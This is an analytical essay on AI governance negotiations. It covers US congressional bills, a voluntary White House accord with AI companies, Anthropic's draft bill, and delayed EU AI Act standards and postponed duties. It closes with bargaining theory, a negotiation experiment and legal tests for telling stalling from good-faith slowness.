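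Cruz was also better placed than almost anyone to fix the problem he described, because as chairman he could have scheduled a committee meeting to debate and amend a bill. Two weeks earlier, he had said the committee was "working hard" on a possible session, but asked whether the two parties could agree. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, had given feedback in the past but was not part of the negotiations. Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz had not released the text of their bill, so outsiders could not compare it with Warner's.

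Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored Warner's bill, asked whether companies heading for some of the largest stock market listings in history would regulate themselves when they could maximise shareholders' profits instead. He wanted Congress to take up the subject in the weeks between the election and the new Congress, or sooner if a catastrophe occurred.

Johnson promised that Congress would keep "steady hands at the wheel" and "continue to assess and further deliberate", but he did not promise a bill. According to Duball, he also said that technological change and "elusive" consensus had made the proposals of an earlier House task force on AI obsolete. The task force had reported less than two years before, in December 2024. If Johnson is right, its proposals went out of date while Congress was failing to act on them, and the next set could too.

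### Dates for the accord

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December 2026, when officials from the administration's AI task force met the six companies. The companies then agreed to form their internal safety teams, hire their external auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. They also promised to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, pointed out that the commitments remained voluntary and that the auditors had no deadline for finishing their work.

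The last promise is looser than the others. Each company "will aim to have" an independent committee of its board meet by 31 January to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A company could keep this promise by trying to arrange the meeting, even if the meeting never took place.

Deadlines still improve the accord. The Seoul commitments suggest that companies respond to a public deadline even when there is no penalty for missing it. Outsiders can easily check whether a company has named an auditor, but it is much harder for them to find out what the auditor may examine or what happens if the company rejects the findings. A company could meet every deadline without changing how it trains or releases its models.

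The task force has until mid-February 2027 to advise on how the government should handle AI. Its 120-day advisory period began when it adopted its charter on 15 October, according to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. The task force also asked the president's scientific advisers for a report on cybersecurity risks, biological risks, and the control of models.

A study like this is a normal step before legislation, and 120 days is short compared with the talks in Geneva or Vienna. But a report doesn't oblige anyone to propose a law, and the president who will receive it has said he doesn't want a law. If the administration tells Congress to wait for the report and then ignores it, the study will have delayed action by others.

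### Blocking state laws

State laws limit what the companies and their allies can gain from federal delay. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Other states have mostly passed narrower laws, on subjects such as chatbots and automated decisions. The longer Congress takes, the more of these laws a company may have to follow.

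Since 2025, Republicans in Congress and the Trump administration have tried several times to block state AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision. An attempt to add a similar provision to the annual defence bill failed later that year.

Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws his administration considered too burdensome. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, so the order also called for a proposed federal law to override them. The White House (2026) has since put forward a National Policy Framework for AI, but Congress has not enacted it.

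Without a national standard, a model sold across the country could face 50 sets of rules, some of them inconsistent, and small companies would have the most trouble following them. People might sincerely want to replace these state laws with one good federal law.

But if Congress bans state laws first and promises a federal standard later, a company that dislikes regulation has no reason to help write the standard. State laws make it less comfortable for the reluctant staller in the earlier example to keep talking without agreeing, and a ban would remove that pressure. The ten-year ban proposed in 2025 contained no federal safety duties to replace the state laws it would have suspended.

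The House bill by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan is harder to describe as a delaying tactic. It would override state laws on AI development for only three years, during which large developers would have to state in published safety frameworks whether their models could pose a catastrophic risk. After that, states could legislate again, which would give Congress a reason to agree on something more permanent. But as of mid-September 2026, the bill did not have enough support to advance, partly because some Democrats and safety advocates disliked its limits on the states.

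Cantwell has said she opposes overriding state laws if the federal standard is too weak. Cruz has said a federal standard must deal with those laws. Both could sincerely want a law and still never agree on one, like Blue and Red in Iklé and Leites's example when their limits do not overlap.

In June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint that proposed writing recent and pending state laws into federal law, an approach it called "reverse federalism". Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, noted that the blueprint appeared the day after an executive order on advanced AI, and in the same week that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders. Others can compare the company's later lobbying with this specific public position, but the blueprint doesn't show how hard OpenAI would work to get such a law passed.

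### Anthropic's draft bill and training delay

Anthropic has asked for regulation more insistently than the other large developers, so it deserves the same scrutiny as a government that says it wants a treaty. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The bill would have been binding, but safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

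Under the draft, the organisations that evaluate AI models would not need a licence. The government could block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That would be hard to prove for a new kind of danger, because the evidence may not exist until the model has caused harm. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

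A weak law can prevent a stronger one, just as a voluntary promise can. In the numerical example, suppose Congress passed a law that gave the public safeguards worth 6. A stronger law worth 8 would then add only 2, while the campaign for it would still cost 3, so its supporters would probably give up. A company might therefore draft a weak law to avoid a stronger one.

Anthropic could also have been trying to write a bill that might pass. Trump opposed new rules and Cruz wanted a role for judges, so a bill that gave a regulator broad power to block models had little chance. A binding law with a high threshold for government action could still be better than the accord, which has no legal force. Since Anthropic circulated the draft privately, the public doesn't know whether it was the company's opening offer or the most it would accept.

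A commercial motive also would not prove that Anthropic was insincere. Lyon gives the example of the aluminium company Alcoa, which cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 22.5 per cent from their 1990 level and then testified in favour of mandatory climate legislation. Alcoa wanted the law to give it credit for those cuts. An AI company that already spends more than its competitors on safety could similarly have a selfish reason to want regulation soon, because a law could make them catch up.

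On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. He said that no incident had prompted the decision, and that the company would use the time to improve security and alignment while continuing smaller-scale research.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Much of the work that leads to stronger models can continue during the delay, and the announcement does not bind any other company.

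The small estimate is a reason not to present the delay as a substitute for regulation. It is less useful for judging the delay's other purpose, since six weeks of security work could make the next model safer even if the delay hardly changed when dangerous capabilities arrived. Anthropic also presumably gives something up by delaying, which makes the delay better evidence of sincerity than a signature on the accord. But the company chose the length of the delay and can end it at any time.

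The delay could make a law more or less likely. Like DuPont's decision, it might show legislators that a leading company can restrain itself and stay in business, which would make a mandatory rule seem economically feasible. It might also let opponents of regulation argue that the companies already slow down when they need to.

### Open opponents and uncertain supporters

Trump and Johnson do not fit the definition of stalling very well, because both publicly opposed new restrictions on AI companies. Johnson's promise of further deliberation might have misled someone who heard only that remark, but two weeks earlier he had told reporters that the industry didn't need the government to slow it down. Advocates of a law therefore know that they have to persuade or outvote them.

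The motives of Cruz and Thune are harder to judge. Both endorsed some kind of federal law, and Thune and Klobuchar had advanced a similar AI bill out of committee in the previous Congress, which suggests that the project was more than an excuse. But as long as their text stayed secret, Cruz and Thune could cite it as a reason not to pass Warner's bill, and they did not have to defend its details. In September, Thune wondered whether their text would get "any traction". John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, did not expect a vote.

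Republicans were divided over binding rules. Josh Hawley supported mandatory testing of frontier models before release. Thom Tillis, who rejected Trump's claim that the danger was a hoax, wanted the industry to design its own rules first, with Congress perhaps turning some of them into law later. His position was close to the view that voluntary steps prepare the way for binding ones. But he was about to retire, so other senators would have to take up the legislation.

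OpenAI and Anthropic have at least put proposals for federal rules in writing. The accord is much weaker evidence of what Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI want, because a company could sign it as a first step towards a law or as a way to avoid one. As long as Trump opposes legislation, even a company that privately prefers delay can call for a law with little risk of getting one soon.

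## Late standards and postponed duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union went further than any of the AI talks described so far when it passed a binding law, the AI Act, in 2024. But the Act's obligations start in stages, and a company that dislikes one gains as much from a year's postponement as it would have from another year of talks.

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its bans on a few uses of AI have applied since February 2025, and its rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, since August 2025. Much of the Act deals with high-risk systems. Some stand alone, such as software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers, and others are part of products the EU already regulates, such as medical devices. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, use suitable data, keep logs and make sure people can oversee it, among other duties.

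### How the duties depend on standards

The Act describes these duties in general terms. A provider must reduce the remaining risks to an "acceptable" level, for instance, but the Act doesn't specify how much bias would be acceptable in software that screens job applicants. The EU has written product laws in this way since 1985, leaving the technical details to standards bodies. The European Commission, the EU's executive, described the process in February 2026 in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions:

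1. The Commission asks a standards body to write a standard for part of a law.
2. A committee of experts drafts it by consensus and opens the draft to public comment.
3. The Commission checks the finished standard against the law. If it is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.
4. From then on, any company that follows the standard has a "presumption of conformity", which means that authorities presume it complies with that part of the law.

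Companies don't have to use the standard. They can prove in some other way that they comply, but then they risk an authority disagreeing.

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, to write standards for the AI Act. The two organisations had set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021.

### Who sits on the committee

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) identified 143 people who appeared to belong to JTC 21, mostly from their LinkedIn pages. Companies employed 54 of them and consultancies another 24, together 55 per cent. Only 13 came from civil society. The Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying, and its complaint led to the Ombudsman's inquiry.

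The Commission replied that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts, according to a questionnaire the committee ran in March 2025. The two figures may conflict less than they seem, since some consultants might call themselves independent. Both figures depend on people describing themselves accurately.

Headcounts don't fully capture a large company's influence, because it can join the national standards body of every country where it has an office, and these bodies hold the votes. One anonymous expert told the Observatory about seeing people from seven countries make very similar points, then learning that they all had the same line manager. The Commission defends industry's role by arguing that nobody can write such standards without its technical knowledge, and that companies are the main users of the standards.

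### Eighteen months late

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, before the Act was law, and set a deadline of April 2025. In the second quarter of 2025 it issued a new request with a deadline of August 2026, according to a committee presentation in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). The first high-risk duties were due to start that month. Even meeting the new deadline would have left almost no time for the Commission to check the standards or for companies to adopt them.

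By September 2025 the committee expected to deliver its first standards in the third or fourth quarter of 2026. The next month CEN and CENELEC took emergency measures, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A small group would finish the six most delayed drafts, and a standard that did well in the public consultation could skip the usual final vote. Comments from the consultation would then have to wait for the next edition. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that some of the committee's experts raised concerns about the measures and that its chair prepared a plan to address those concerns.

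The first AI Act standard to appear in the Official Journal was EN 18286, on quality management. The Commission announced it on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. That was eighteen months after the original deadline for the whole set of standards, and eleven weeks after companies were originally supposed to start complying.

### Who slowed the drafting

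There are good innocent explanations for the delay. The committee told governments that the standards were complex and the first of their kind, that consensus took time, and that many of its experts had never drafted a standard before. In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, Smith describes hundreds of experts from 35 countries arguing over working methods and rules of participation. In an earlier post, Smith wrote that the EU had asked for standards in areas with no established practice to write down. He also noted that European standards are often late, and that the revision of one for cement had gone on for over a decade.

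The drafts also needed a lot of work. The Commission reviewed all of them in February 2025, two months before the first deadline, and found problems with their scope, their level of detail and how they fitted together.

The evidence for deliberate delay comes mainly from the Observatory's interviews. An expert told it that large American technology companies had pushed hard for JTC 21 to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. The Commission found that standard unsuitable because it deals with risks to the organisation, while the Act addresses risks to people's health, safety and rights. The Observatory says the dispute delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year. Some interviewees suspected that big technology companies wanted such delays because they preferred to keep the work in international bodies.

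This is thin evidence of stalling. The interviewees were anonymous, and adopting an existing standard normally saves time. A company that sells worldwide also has an honest reason to want the same standard everywhere. And the dispute can't explain most of the lateness, because quality management was the first subject on which the committee finished a standard the Commission accepted, and the other drafts took longer.

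No public evidence shows that a particular company or government deliberately slowed the drafting. But any such evidence would be hard for outsiders to find, because the committee's minutes and working papers are confidential. Its online platform lists the national body that appointed each expert, but not the expert's employer. In an April 2026 letter, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho called the lack of access to agendas, minutes and membership a significant issue (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026).

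The European Ombudsman's inquiry ended in November 2026 with no finding of maladministration, according to the case record accompanying the European Commission's reply (2026). She still asked the Commission to make the drafting of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### From "no pause" to a postponement

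On 3 July 2025 the chief executives of 46 companies, including Airbus, ASML, Mistral and Carrefour, published a letter asking the Commission to "stop the clock" on the Act for two years. They wanted the pause to cover both the high-risk duties and the rules for general-purpose models, which were due to start 30 days later, according to the Lexington Institute's *EU Rebuffs Its Leading Companies; Pushes Ahead with Stringent AI Act*. Euronews' *Privacy, consumer groups warn against delays and backtracking on AI Act* reported that privacy and consumer groups opposed any delay.

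The Commission refused the next day. "There is no grace period. There is no pause," its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said, according to Techzine's *EU sticks to AI Act timeline despite pressure from companies*.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a postponement after all, in its Digital Omnibus package of amendments. The high-risk duties would start once standards or other support were available, but no later than December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for products, according to FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act Implementation Faces Further Delays as August 2026 Deadline Approaches*. Opponents of the duties would have had a reason to slow the standards committee's work, because late standards could have delayed the duties until those final dates.

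The European Parliament and the member states replaced this arrangement with fixed dates. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, and the amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The first high-risk duties had been due to start six days later.

| High-risk systems | Old start date | New start date | Postponement |
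|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Part of regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The new dates are the latest that the Commission's proposal would have allowed. Companies therefore get the full postponement even if the standards arrive early, but they no longer get extra time automatically if the standards are late.

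The law firm CMS attributes the postponement to late standards, late guidance and the slow creation of national authorities to enforce the Act. The Commission already knew the standards would be late when it ruled out a pause. Euronews (2025) had reported in April that they would slip into 2026, and Regnier had responded that the Commission might offer companies temporary alternatives. But over the summer, the committee's forecast for the standards moved past the date on which the duties were due to start. That could have changed officials' minds, though it could also have given them a pretext for granting what the companies wanted.

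The companies that signed the letter asked openly for a delay, so they were not stalling. The signatories Techzine names are also mostly European, while the Observatory's interviewees suspected the big technology companies behind the push for the international standard. No public evidence connects the letter to the slow drafting. Still, the signatories' best argument was that the standards were late, whatever the reason.

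### Could companies have complied without standards?

The companies' complaint was reasonable, because a provider that guessed wrongly about what counts as acceptable bias might have to redesign its product or pay a fine. Smith wrote that proving compliance without standards is more complex and expensive, and gave the example of the EU's cybersecurity rules for radio equipment. Until the standards for those rules were ready, nearly all manufacturers had to plan on paying outside assessors instead of checking their own products. Small companies would probably find such costs hardest to bear. Several countries had also not yet named the authority that would supervise the Act, so some companies had nobody to ask.

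The AI Act never made compliance depend on the standards. Its text had been public since July 2024, so a company could start keeping logs, documenting its system and training people to oversee it without waiting for them. Postponing duties because standards are late rewards lateness, and some of the companies that benefit help to write the standards. People rejected for a job or a loan by an AI system wait longer for the Act's protection.

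The companies' case for delay is strongest for duties such as limiting bias, where nobody knew how much would be enough, and weaker for keeping records. Lawmakers could have postponed only the unclear duties, but they postponed most of the high-risk duties together. The length of the delay is easier to defend, because companies will have roughly a year to apply the remaining standards if these arrive around the end of 2026, as CEN and CENELEC planned.

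### The Commission's unused power

When standards are missing, the Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" for high-risk systems, provided it has requested standards and certain other conditions hold (*Article 41*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). The Act's preamble calls this "an exceptional fall back solution" and lists delay among the reasons for using it (Springlex). It adds that the Commission should first consider whether technical complexity caused the delay.

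The Commission did not use the power for the late standards. Its officials told members of the European Parliament they were not considering it, according to MLex's *EU Commission not considering mandatory requirements despite AI standards delays*. In February 2026 the Commission told the Ombudsman that it was concerned about the delay but had no plans for common specifications. It said it might publish guidance instead, and would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate. It also said it valued the consensus among industry and society that standards reflect.

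Article 41 put little pressure on the committee. The Commission could choose whether to act, so missing a deadline had no automatic consequence. The article also applied only from 2 August 2026, the day the first high-risk duties were due to start. The Commission could have prepared a text before then, but companies would have had no time to adapt to it. A company worried about legal uncertainty might also have welcomed common specifications, which are meant to help providers comply. The committee's experts stood to lose mainly their influence over the text.

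The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* reports that wealthy companies can shape standards to suit themselves. Karen Yeung and her co-author Shaw therefore argue that the Commission should write common specifications for digital products that cause serious political disagreement. This would at least make it clear whom to blame for a delay, but it might not make the work faster, since the Commission's own guidance was late too.

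### The code of practice for general-purpose models

Developers of general-purpose models must document their models and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Those with the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks. Instead of waiting for standards, the EU arranged for a code of practice that explains how to meet these duties. Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties bind developers whether or not they sign.

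Thirteen independent experts wrote the code, with contributions from more than 1,000 interested parties, according to the law firm King & Spalding. They published a first draft in November 2024 and missed their deadline of 2 May 2025. Companies including Google asked for extra time to comply with the code, Euronews (2025) reported, and officials discussed waiting until the end of the year to put it into practice. The experts delivered the final version on 10 July 2025, ten weeks late and three weeks before the duties started.

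Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that had signed by the time the duties started. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta openly refused to sign, but this did not exempt it from the law.

Article 56(9) of the Act gave the Commission a fallback here too, letting it impose common rules if the code was not ready by 2 August 2025 or was inadequate. A developer that dragged out the drafting would therefore still have faced the duties that August, and might have had to follow rules written without its help. But the Commission could not fine developers under these rules until August 2026, which weakened the pressure. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

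| | Standards for high-risk systems | Code for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Original deadline | April 2025 | 2 May 2025 |
| First accepted result | One standard, October 2026 | The whole code, summer 2025 |
| Who drafted | Hundreds of experts, by consensus | 13 experts, after consultation |
| Fallback | The Commission may write common specifications | The Commission may impose common rules |
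| Start of the duties | Moved from August 2026 to December 2027 for stand-alone systems | Stayed at August 2025 |

Both the code and the standards had a fallback that the Commission could choose to use. It did not need the code's fallback, Article 56(9), and chose not to use the one for the standards. Because both had one, the existence of a fallback can't by itself explain why the code was finished more quickly. Article 56(9) may have been the more credible threat, because it had a fixed date and applied to a small group of developers who were following the drafting closely, but nobody has shown that it changed what they did.

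Other differences probably mattered more. The code's thirteen experts could settle a dispute among themselves, while JTC 21 needed agreement among hundreds. The code covers a few dozen similar companies at most, but the standards have to work for products as different as medical devices and recruitment software. They also have to be precise enough for different assessors to reach the same result, whereas a code can describe good practice more loosely. The Observatory's criticism of industry influence also applies to the code, since model developers had their own workshops with its chairs.

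The start date for the general-purpose duties was also harder to move. The Omnibus took eight months to become law, so in July 2025 nobody could have amended the Act in time to stop those duties from starting in August. The high-risk duties were still thirteen months away, which left enough time to postpone them. The code may also have helped keep the August date in place, because the Commission could more easily refuse a pause when it expected the code within days.

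The comparison gives some support to fixed dates, and less to fallback powers that an authority may decline to use. When a duty starts on a date that is hard to change, delaying the guidance doesn't delay the duty and only leaves companies to comply without guidance. The high-risk duties also had such a date until lawmakers moved it. Lawmakers could move the new dates too, and if important standards are still missing in mid-2027, companies could repeat the argument that succeeded in 2026.

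## How to tell stalling from slowness in good faith

Outsiders can't tell whether anyone on the committee writing the EU's AI standards wanted them to be late, and much the same is true of the other cases. A party acting in good faith may take as long as one that is stalling, so the length of the talks is weak evidence of motive.

### Why sincere parties can take years

Two governments can both want an agreement and still go years without one. The political scientist James Fearon argued in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) that such delays are more likely when governments expect the agreement to last.

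Earlier theorists concentrated on enforcement. They thought governments with a long future together would cooperate more easily, because each could punish the other's cheating later. Fearon accepted this, but pointed out that governments have to agree on terms before they can enforce them, and a long future makes agreement harder.

In his model, two governments choose between two possible agreements. Each favours a different one, but both would rather have either than none. Both lose something every year they go without an agreement, and the first to give in gets the agreement it likes less. If the agreement will last only a year, better terms bring one year's benefit, and a government that holds out soon loses more than that. If it will last for decades, better terms bring a benefit every year, so a long wait can be worthwhile.

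If neither government gives in at once, the average delay in years is:

(x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

Here x and y are what the two agreements are worth to the first government, on a scale from 0 to 1. The governments lose c₁ and c₂ by going without an agreement, and r is the yearly rate at which they discount future benefits. In Fearon's example x is 1, y is 0, c₁ and c₂ are both 5, and r is 10 per cent. The average delay is then 1 / (0.1 × 10), or one year. If the governments were more patient and r were 2 per cent, the average delay would be five years, although neither government would be any less willing to sign.

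The model allows only two possible agreements, so it leaves out compromise. Fearon accepted that the delay might disappear if governments could agree on something in between. But he noted that long standoffs can still occur when neither side knows how badly the other needs a deal, because each side can hold out to show that it can manage without one.

The Uruguay Round of trade talks fits Fearon's argument quite well. The United States and the European Community let a deadline pass three times while each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies. Fearon thought they bargained so hard because they expected the result to bind them. Governments signed the agreement in 1994.

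A government may therefore fight over every word of a binding text because it intends to comply. Fearon also expected that if governments think nobody could enforce an agreement, they have no reason to bargain seriously and may sign something vague for political purposes.

Fearon listed other honest causes of delay, including the complexity of the subject, disagreement among scientists about what a policy would do, and the time leaders need to win support at home, which was the American difficulty at Copenhagen. Technical uncertainty is a particularly good excuse in AI, because researchers often don't know how to measure the risk a rule is meant to limit. Dustin Tingley, another political scientist, describes a related problem. A party that expects to grow stronger can't credibly promise not to use its strength later, so the other side may refuse a deal that looks good today. A country falling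 behind in AI could sincerely fear this.

Fearon applied his theory to the disarmament talks of the 1950s and disagreed with Evangelista's view that the United States was in Deadlock. He argued that Eisenhower and Dulles knew the arms race was expensive but thought the Soviet economy would give out first. In June 1955 Dulles wrote that American military potential was a source of bargaining power that "should not be cheaply relinquished". On this reading, the United States wanted an agreement later, on better terms.

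A government that rejects every agreement now within reach, and keeps talking so that others will wait, is stalling even if it would sign something ten years later. So a government's willingness to sign later would not clear it of stalling in 1955. Fearon judged that the bargaining of the 1950s was not serious, especially on the American side.

### An experiment with concealed stallers

Historians usually have to infer whether a negotiator was sincere, but Glozman and colleagues ran a negotiation workshop in which they decided this themselves. They put 38 students of law, business and cognitive science in 19 pairs. One student in each pair represented a technology company that wanted to expand a factory, and the other a government ministry. Each pair had to agree on a grant of up to $400 million and on how many of the new workers the company would hire locally.

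The pairs negotiated by instant message in three 20-minute sessions spread over a week. Every ministry negotiator and ten of the company negotiators scored best by reaching an agreement. The researchers told the other nine company negotiators that the ministry's official was about to retire and that the successor would offer a better deal. These nine scored more if the sessions ended without an agreement, but got nothing if the ministry lost patience and gave the permit to a competitor. The researchers suggested no tactics to them.

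Nine of the ten sincere pairs reached an agreement, but only two of the nine pairs with a concealed staller did. Of the other seven, five ran out of time and two ended when the ministry broke off the talks.

| What the company negotiators did | Stallers | Sincere |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to reply | 33 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Time before the first concrete offer | 27 minutes | 17 minutes |
| Made a first offer without prompting | 3 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
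| Messages about the actual terms | 8.0 | 16.6 |
| References to outside constraints, such as shareholders | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| General statements in favour of cooperation | 5.4 | 2.2 |
| Average grant demanded near the end | $333 million | $231 million |
| Sent a representative who could not sign | 4 of 9 | 0 of 10 |
| Cancelled the second session | 1 of 9 | 1 of 10 |

The stallers' opening demands for money did not differ significantly from those of the sincere negotiators. They raised their demands only late in the week, when the ministry had less to gain by leaving. They talked more about cooperation but wrote half as many messages about the terms. Several who sent a representative told the ministry they were required to, although the rules left the choice to them. When the ministry asked for extra contact, the stallers agreed to every request for email and refused every request for another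 live chat, perhaps because email let them control the pace.

The ministry negotiators mostly failed to notice the stalling. Afterwards they rated, from 1 to 5, how much they thought the company had wanted to avoid an agreement. The average was 2.2 for the stallers and 2.0 for the sincere negotiators, a difference too small to mean anything. They also did not rate the stallers as significantly more inclined to play for time, though the stallers admitted doing so. One ministry negotiator talked so much that she overlooked her counterpart's silence.

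The stallers' partners did like them less. On all 14 scales of feelings and attitudes, such as frustration and professionalism, the stallers did worse on average. The researchers suggest that people may sense insincerity without recognising it. But participants filled in the questionnaire after the talks, when most of the stallers' partners had just failed to get a deal, so they may simply have been annoyed by the result. The scales also overlap, and when the researchers combined them into three broader scores, none of the differences was statistically significant at the usual level.

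With only 19 pairs, the exact figures could easily be wrong. The participants were students with a week to bargain and no career at stake, and they could not see each other's faces. A diplomat might hide stalling better than they did, but the other delegations would also have more experience and years of records to study.

No single tactic was enough to identify the stallers. Glozman and colleagues compare false negotiation to a syndrome, which doctors diagnose from several symptoms because each symptom can have other causes.

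### What courts look for

Judges and arbitrators have to tell stalling from slowness in good faith when a treaty or statute obliges the parties to negotiate. Most AI talks impose no such duty, so a government can stall in them without breaking the law. The legal tests for stalling are still useful, because the people who wrote them had to reach a decision on incomplete evidence.

In the *Lake Lanoux Arbitration (France v. Spain)* (1957), the tribunal held that a state can breach a duty to negotiate by breaking off talks without justification, delaying abnormally, disregarding agreed procedures, or systematically refusing to consider the other side's proposals or interests. The case concerned a French plan to divert water from a lake in the Pyrenees that fed a river used by about 18,000 Spanish farmers. Spain argued that France could not go ahead without its agreement, but the tribunal disagreed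 because Spain could then have blocked the project by refusing everything. According to the environmental law portal InforMEA, the tribunal also considered how the talks had developed when it judged whether France had taken enough account of Spain's interests.

The International Court of Justice (1969) added a test in a dispute between West Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands over the North Sea seabed. Negotiations had to be "meaningful", which they are not if a party insists on its position "without contemplating any modification of it". The talks of 1965 and 1966 failed this test, but a party can fail it without stalling. Denmark and the Netherlands were apparently sincere. They were convinced that the law already settled where the boundary should run, so they saw no reason to move. After the court ruled against them, the three countries agreed on new boundaries within two years.

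In the International Court of Justice's *Application of Interim Accord* (2011), Greece accused the country now called North Macedonia of negotiating in bad faith over its name. The two governments had talked for 16 years, and leaders on both sides had sometimes sounded inflexible. The court held that the lack of a result did not establish bad faith, which required "clear and convincing evidence". It looked instead at how each government had responded to proposals. In 2008 a UN mediator suggested "Republic of Macedonia (Skopje)". North Macedonia was willing to put this name to a referendum, but Greece turned the name down. Greece had also changed its position in 2007, when it accepted that the name could include "Macedonia". The court rejected Greece's accusation, and the two governments settled the name in 2018.

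American labour law has a more detailed test, because employers must bargain with unions in good faith but don't have to make concessions. An employer that only goes through the motions is guilty of "surface bargaining". The National Labor Relations Board's *ACL Corporation d/b/a Atlanta Hilton and Tower* (1984) lists seven signs of bad faith:

- delaying tactics
- unreasonable demands
- changing working conditions unilaterally
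- trying to bypass the union
- sending negotiators without enough authority
- withdrawing terms the parties have already agreed
- scheduling meetings arbitrarily

Officials can still disagree about whether the signs show stalling. At the Atlanta hotel, management's spokesman rejected the union's proposals "categorically" and talked for about 45 minutes about the economy. At later meetings, he kept asking for a one-year extension of the old contract. Five months after the talks began, the hotel offered a raise of 20 cents an hour, starting the following May. When the union's negotiator said he saw no change in the hotel's position, the spokesman answered, "Well, that fulfills our obligation."

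An administrative law judge found that a hotel had bargained in bad faith. The board reversed him on the same undisputed facts and called the hotel's conduct hard bargaining. It gave the hotel credit for attending 13 sessions, offering a raise, agreeing in principle to a proposal on sick leave, and having reached an earlier contract with the union. It added that a party may stand firm if it reasonably thinks that its position is fair or that it is strong enough to get its way. This is hard to reconcile with the International Court's 1969 test, under which simply standing firm can make negotiations meaningless.

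In other cases the National Labor Relations Board has examined the proposals themselves, and has said that it may infer bad faith if an employer's proposals, taken together, would leave workers with substantially fewer rights than they would have with no contract. That is a good way to recognise one of Nogee's jokers. In a case where a judge had found an employer's proposals "not designed to reach agreement", the board explained that employers may have to repay a union's negotiating expenses after extreme surface bargaining. No international body can impose a similar penalty on a government that wastes other delegations' time.

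### Six signs

The experiment and the legal cases point to six things an outsider can look for.

1. What does the party do when others meet its demand? A sincere party should move closer to signing, while a staller needs a new objection.
2. Does it reopen points the parties had settled? A new government or new evidence can be an honest reason, but a staller benefits from having the same argument twice.
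3. Can its delegates make a deal? Most need approval from home for something unexpected. It is more suspicious if they still have no instructions on a proposal that everyone saw coming.
4. Will it accept any end date? A party may reasonably say that a particular date is too early. It is harder to explain why it would refuse every date.
5. Does it make counterproposals the other side could accept? Objections alone don't help anyone find an agreement, and a proposal with a joker in it is no better.
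6. Does it accept costly restraint during the talks? A party that pauses the activity under discussion gives up much of what it could gain by delay.

These signs apply to individual parties, not to the talks as a whole. The table therefore covers one participant from each case, chosen because its motives are in dispute.

| Case and participant | Demand met | Settled points | Authority | End date | Counterproposal | Restraint |
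|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disarmament, 1955: United States | Suspended its old terms after Moscow accepted several | Reopened by the same step | Government divided | Unknown | Open Skies | None; the arms build-up continued |
| Forests, 2000: United States | Supported the forum it had proposed | Unknown | Unknown | Five years, with no duty to decide | A forum instead of treaty talks | Unknown |
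| Climate and shipping: Saudi Arabia | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Asked for a year's delay on shipping | An investment option for shipowners | Unknown |
| Autonomous weapons, 2026: Russia | Objected again after others gave up a guaranteed protocol | Sought late deletions from the draft | Reported no instructions to accept "negotiations" | 2028, with legal force undecided | More discussion | Unknown |
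| AI summits and dialogues: China | Unknown | Unknown | Specialists in US relations led the 2024 talks | Unknown | A world AI organisation | Unknown |
| US AI bills: Senators Cruz and Thune | Unknown | Unknown | High, through the committee and the Senate floor | No date given | Their own bill, with the text unpublished | Does not apply |
| EU AI standards: companies on the committee | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | An existing international standard | Unknown |

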